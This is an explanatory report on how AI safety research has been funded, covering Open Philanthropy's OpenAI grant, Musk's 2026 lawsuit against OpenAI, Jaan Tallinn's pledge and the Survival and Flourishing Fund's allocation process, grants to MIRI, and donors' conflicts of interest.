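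The write-up disclosed unusually close personal ties. Amodei and another researcher, Paul Christiano, were among the people whose technical judgement Open Philanthropy trusted most. Both advised it while working at OpenAI, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy talked to other laboratories and safety groups before it decided, but no outside panel compared OpenAI with other candidates, whereas FLI's panel had compared its applicants in 2015.

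A serious objection to the grant is that money set aside for AI safety helped to build one of the world's leading AI developers. The objection is stronger because Musk stopped his quarterly payments. He had been giving at a rate of $20 million a year, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year replaced half of what OpenAI lost. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, more than 30 times the whole grant, and OpenAI's later growth depended on investment on that scale. The grant's main financial effect was probably to help sustain OpenAI for the two years before Microsoft invested, and OpenAI might have found another donor for that.

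Open Philanthropy says it was buying influence, but the results are mixed. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board and the grant was still running, OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary. It then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, but they could take more than $250 billion before the remaining profits went to the nonprofit. A deal that July gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. Karnofsky's seat did not prevent any of these changes, though Open Philanthropy had not promised to keep OpenAI noncommercial, and he may have won concessions on safety in private.

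Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI outlasted its grant. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. By that time the board's formal powers mattered less than the loyalty of OpenAI's employees and the support of Microsoft.

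Some of the research is just as hard to classify. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a way of training a system on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. They developed it as safety research, since it lets people correct a machine without writing down an exact goal. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell. The grant may have supported this work, but Christiano and Amodei were already at OpenAI and might have done it anyway.

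### What Musk could enforce

Karnofsky's seat gave Open Philanthropy a vote at OpenAI. Musk had no vote after February 2018, and when he sued in 2024 he had to rely on two conditions he said he had attached to his gifts: that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source, meaning it would share its technology freely. His gift to FLI had come with a fixed yearly spending limit, but for OpenAI the judge cited no gift agreement setting out his terms, only his testimony and documents from the laboratory's early years.

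OpenAI argued that Musk could not enforce any conditions because, legally, he had not been the donor. It said he had given his money to Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, which then owned it and made their own donations. It also argued that he could not claim to have kept control of the money after taking the tax benefits of giving it up. OpenAI's lawyers relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab*, a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court ruled that a donor could not sue over the fees charged by his donor-advised fund. They added that no court had ever let someone who gave through a donor-advised fund or a fiscal sponsor sue the charity that ultimately received the money for breach of charitable trust.

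Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument on 15 January 2026. She wrote that Pinkert had sued his fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the final recipient for breaking the terms of a gift. Musk had also kept, and used, the right to advise the funds where to send the money. She thought that barring donors who gave through intermediaries from suing would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

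The judge also had to consider whether there was a trust to enforce. Under the legal guidelines both sides cited, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations. The judge replied that a specific purpose can be the same as the charity's existing mission. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though research hospitals do medical research anyway. By the same reasoning, Musk could have given on condition that a nonprofit stay a nonprofit. Whether he had done so was a question for the trial.

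The ruling was significant for donors because it meant a person could give up ownership of money, take the tax deduction, and still go to court over how the last charity in the chain used it. OpenAI reasonably argued that this comes close to letting donors give money away and still control it, since Musk's payments into the funds were unconditional on paper. But this was one trial judge's decision, and other courts do not have to follow it.

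The trial did not settle whether Musk's conditions existed. He had dropped his fraud claims shortly before it began, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed with its finding and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and never reached the allegations.

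The time limit for suing was three years, so Musk's case was at risk if he knew, or should have known, before August 2021 what OpenAI was doing. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither message, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He maintained that he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

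The day after the verdict, Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that the result would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Despite its headline, The Decoder reported only the announcement, not a filed appeal. Goldman reported that the judge suggested Musk would find it hard to win, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if he won on timing, he would still have to prove that he had attached conditions to his gifts and that OpenAI had broken them.

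## How each funder gave in later years

Musk sued over conditions on his gifts, but the judge could cite no gift agreement that contained them. Open Philanthropy put far more in writing. In its early years, its paid staff investigated each possible grant, consulted researchers, and published their reasons for the grant, their reservations, and a plan for checking on progress. The 2017 review of FLI's competition resulted from this process.

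### Open Philanthropy's grants

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted about $5.5 million over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, for Stuart Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell had won the largest ordinary project award in FLI's competition, and this grant was 16 times as large. It paid for a group of researchers, so a student could work on AI safety for several years without waiting each year for news of the next instalment. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with $11.4 million for another five years. By then its public explanations of its grants had become much shorter, often only a few sentences, so outsiders know less about why it made the later ones.

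Open Philanthropy also kept supporting FLI, and lists five further grants up to 2020, worth $726,000 in total. It filed these under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and only the 2015 grant under AI, so a total of the grants it labels as AI would leave them out.

The usual figure for Open Philanthropy's total AI safety giving is $336 million. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, lists it alongside more than $4 billion in grants to all causes since 2014. But Stephen McAleese had already reported $336 million in a survey of AI safety funding in mid-2023, so the figure probably omits everything since then. According to the wiki, Open Philanthropy spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024. Adding that to the $336 million gives roughly $390 million by the end of 2024, not counting the second half of 2023.

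Open Philanthropy's individual grants have since grown. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which is more than the funder's entire commitment to OpenAI. In 2026 Open Philanthropy also began looking for people to start new organisations, through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*. This approach is closer to Tallinn's early seed support than to Open Philanthropy's older habit of investigating existing groups.

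AI safety is still a minor part of Open Philanthropy's work. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to global health programmes that GiveWell recommends (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

### Tallinn's pledge

After a decade of giving at his own discretion, Tallinn committed to a formula. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) set out his policies on giving and a commitment for 2020 to 2024. By the end of that period, the amount depended on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, which was $2,100, for a total of $42 million.

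He gave more than that. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in "endpoint grants", meaning grants that reached the organisations that would use the money, plus $2 million for administration and software. The pledge ended in 2024, but he made over $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the grant programme that allocates much of his giving.

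The table's figures for 2019 to 2024 are sums of the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The last row comes from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Year | SFF funding, all causes |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
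| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

The sum is about $146 million, but Tallinn has not paid all of it. Other donors joined some of the early rounds, and from late 2023 SFF's figures are for money it expected to pay out. Tallinn also gives outside SFF, whose two rounds in 2024 came to less than half of the $51 million he reported for that year.

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes to AI safety, though the share varies. According to Longterm Wiki, it was 86 percent in 2025, or about $29 million. Biosecurity came second, with $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for SecureBio, a separate nonprofit. The fund planned a broader programme for 2026. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $2 million to $4 million each for rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Those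 three rounds, whose main subject is not AI safety, would make up about 30 percent of the budget.

### How SFF divides the money

Organisations apply to SFF with a single form, which also serves as a request for a "speculation grant", a quick payment that usually arrives within a month of approval. Individuals chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser approve these grants. They also control entry to the full funding round, because a speculation grant guarantees a place in it, and over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

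A group of recommenders, twelve of them in 2025, then studies the applications. For each applicant, a recommender enters a curve showing how much good each extra dollar would do. The curve slopes downward because an organisation normally spends its first dollars on its most urgent needs. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves. Tallinn also enters a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar.

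Software then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the recommender Tallinn values most at that point and assigns that step's money to the applicant this recommender values most. Tallinn can make final changes before SFF publishes the result. A round takes six to eight months.

Suppose there is $300,000 to give in steps of $100,000. Ana and Ben are the recommenders, and a laboratory and a policy institute have applied.

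| Value placed on | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting Ana decide (funder) | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Letting Ben decide (funder) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| The laboratory (Ana) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| The institute (Ana) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The laboratory (Ben) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The institute (Ben) | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The funder values Ana's first decision at 9 and Ben's at 8, so Ana goes first and funds the laboratory. Her second decision is worth 7 to the funder, less than Ben's first, so Ben goes next and funds the institute. Ana then goes again, because her 7 is higher than the 5 for Ben's second decision. With $100,000 already given to each applicant, she rates further funding at 6 for the laboratory and 4 for the institute, so she chooses the laboratory, which ends up with $200,000.

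If the software had averaged Ana's and Ben's scores instead, the institute would have received the $200,000. Ben's zeros would have counted against the laboratory, whereas in SFF's system they only stop him from funding it himself. SFF designed its system to support projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the choice. SFF partly balances this with an artificial recommender, which averages everyone's curves and directed $3.6 million of the 2025 round.

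In earlier rounds, the system had the side effect of favouring applicants with plausible plans for a lot of money. The standard curve for the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to zero at the last one the organisation could use. After $500,000, an extra dollar for an organisation that could use $1 million still had half the value of the first, while an extra dollar for one that could use only $500,000 had none.

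In 2025 SFF began making some awards as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year was in matching pledges. Recipients chose their own matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents for every outside dollar, so it would have to raise almost $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000.

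### Two judgements of MIRI

Tallinn had backed MIRI since 2009 because he trusted its staff and could find no mistake in its argument. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and several outside academics assess the quality of MIRI's papers, and the reviews were mostly unfavourable. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because MIRI's approach might turn out to matter and partly because MIRI had drawn people into the field.

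A year later Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A machine-learning researcher from outside its usual circle had written a very favourable review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was also spending more on other AI safety groups by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

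Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant came from another donor, Ben Delo. Open Philanthropy relied on a committee of people from the effective altruism movement to set the size of both grants. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its new research in 2018, so another review of its papers would have had little to assess. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

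Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI total about $14 million, more than eight times the $1.6 million attributed to Tallinn in MIRI's list of contributors. Open Philanthropy was more sceptical of MIRI's research than Tallinn was, but it had a much larger budget and was willing to fund work it doubted for a small chance of great value.

Tallinn's delegates also changed their minds about MIRI. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), they recommended only $54,000 for MIRI that year. In 2025 they recommended $1,607,000, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge. By then MIRI had turned from technical research to campaigning for an international halt to superhuman AI development, so the recommenders were judging a rather different organisation. Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders in 2025, but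 nearly all of MIRI's award came from a panel on which neither sat. SFF's rules in an earlier round barred recommenders from funding groups where they had a conflict of interest.

### The Musk Foundation

Musk's charity has no paid staff and is led by Musk and two volunteers, according to the Deccan Herald article on its tax filings. It has nothing like Open Philanthropy's investigations or SFF's panels. Its only confirmed later gift to AI safety is a $4 million grant to FLI in 2021. News reports on its filings for 2022 and 2023 mention no others, and much of its money went to schools and charities connected with Musk or his companies.

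The Musk Foundation had the money to give more to AI safety. American law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year, and taxes any shortfall not made up by the end of the following year. The foundation fell short by $41 million in 2021, $234 million in 2022 and $421 million in 2023, when it held more than $9 billion. Five percent of $9 billion is $450 million, more than Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in total up to that year.

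### Investments in AI companies

Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz all have a stake in the industry that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind ended when Google bought the company in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million and included money from Moskovitz. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, had married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work at the company.

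Critics object that a donor who owns part of an AI company gains when it grows, and may steer money away from people who want to slow it down. Grantees may also hold back criticism without being asked. The 2025 SFF round is some evidence against the first worry. SFF recommended funding for MIRI, which wants companies such as Anthropic to stop, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which monitors how AI companies handle safety. The second worry is harder to test, because nobody can list the criticisms grantees decided not to publish.

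Tallinn has accepted much of the objection. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in AI companies to gain a voice in them and to take the place of less careful investors, and that the plan had not worked. He said of Anthropic that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that having one was also "proliferation".

Moskovitz and Tuna responded by moving much of their Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Open Philanthropy has also pledged future equity from its own AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). These steps remove the chance of private profit but not the conflict of interest, because a grantmaker that wants to buy more mosquito nets still has a reason to hope that AI shares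 rise.

In March 2023, Musk incorporated xAI and signed an open letter from FLI calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. When he presented xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. That was also the reasoning behind OpenAI in 2015.

### Dependence on a few donors

Longterm Wiki estimates that Open Philanthropy provides about 60 percent of external funding for AI safety, which presumably means money from outside the AI companies. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If Open Philanthropy's $50 million was 60 percent of the total in 2024, all other donors together gave about $33 million, and Tallinn alone may well have given more than that. But a lower share for Open Philanthropy would mean a higher one for Tallinn, so the field would still depend heavily on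 two sources, and an organisation that both turn down has few other funders to approach.

The donors' social circles add to the problem. Asked why he gives so much in the United States, Tallinn said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it lived around San Francisco, with a few more in Oxford. He said he found his collaborators there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose salary at CSER came partly from Tallinn's seed money in 2012, was an SFF recommender in 2025.

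Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have both tried to bring in other donors. Tallinn called the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) money "ridiculously contested" and introduced the matching pledges to push applicants to raise funds more widely. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists further projects the fund would support if it had more to give. Open Philanthropy has started to advise other donors, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that Good Ventures was nearing the level of spending its founders had planned.

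The largest new source of funding is likely to be the AI companies' own shareholders and employees. Stan reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market. Anthropic had listed by late November 2026. Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the share prices of the companies being scrutinized.

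Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the same worry about the older donors and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes already depend heavily on AI. He asks how likely the leading companies are to lose some 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted put the chance at 10 percent or higher, citing an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude. Another comment was that a crash might matter less than it seems, because it would probably mean AI was advancing more slowly and the field needed less money. That may hold for research on future systems, but the systems already in use would still need testing.
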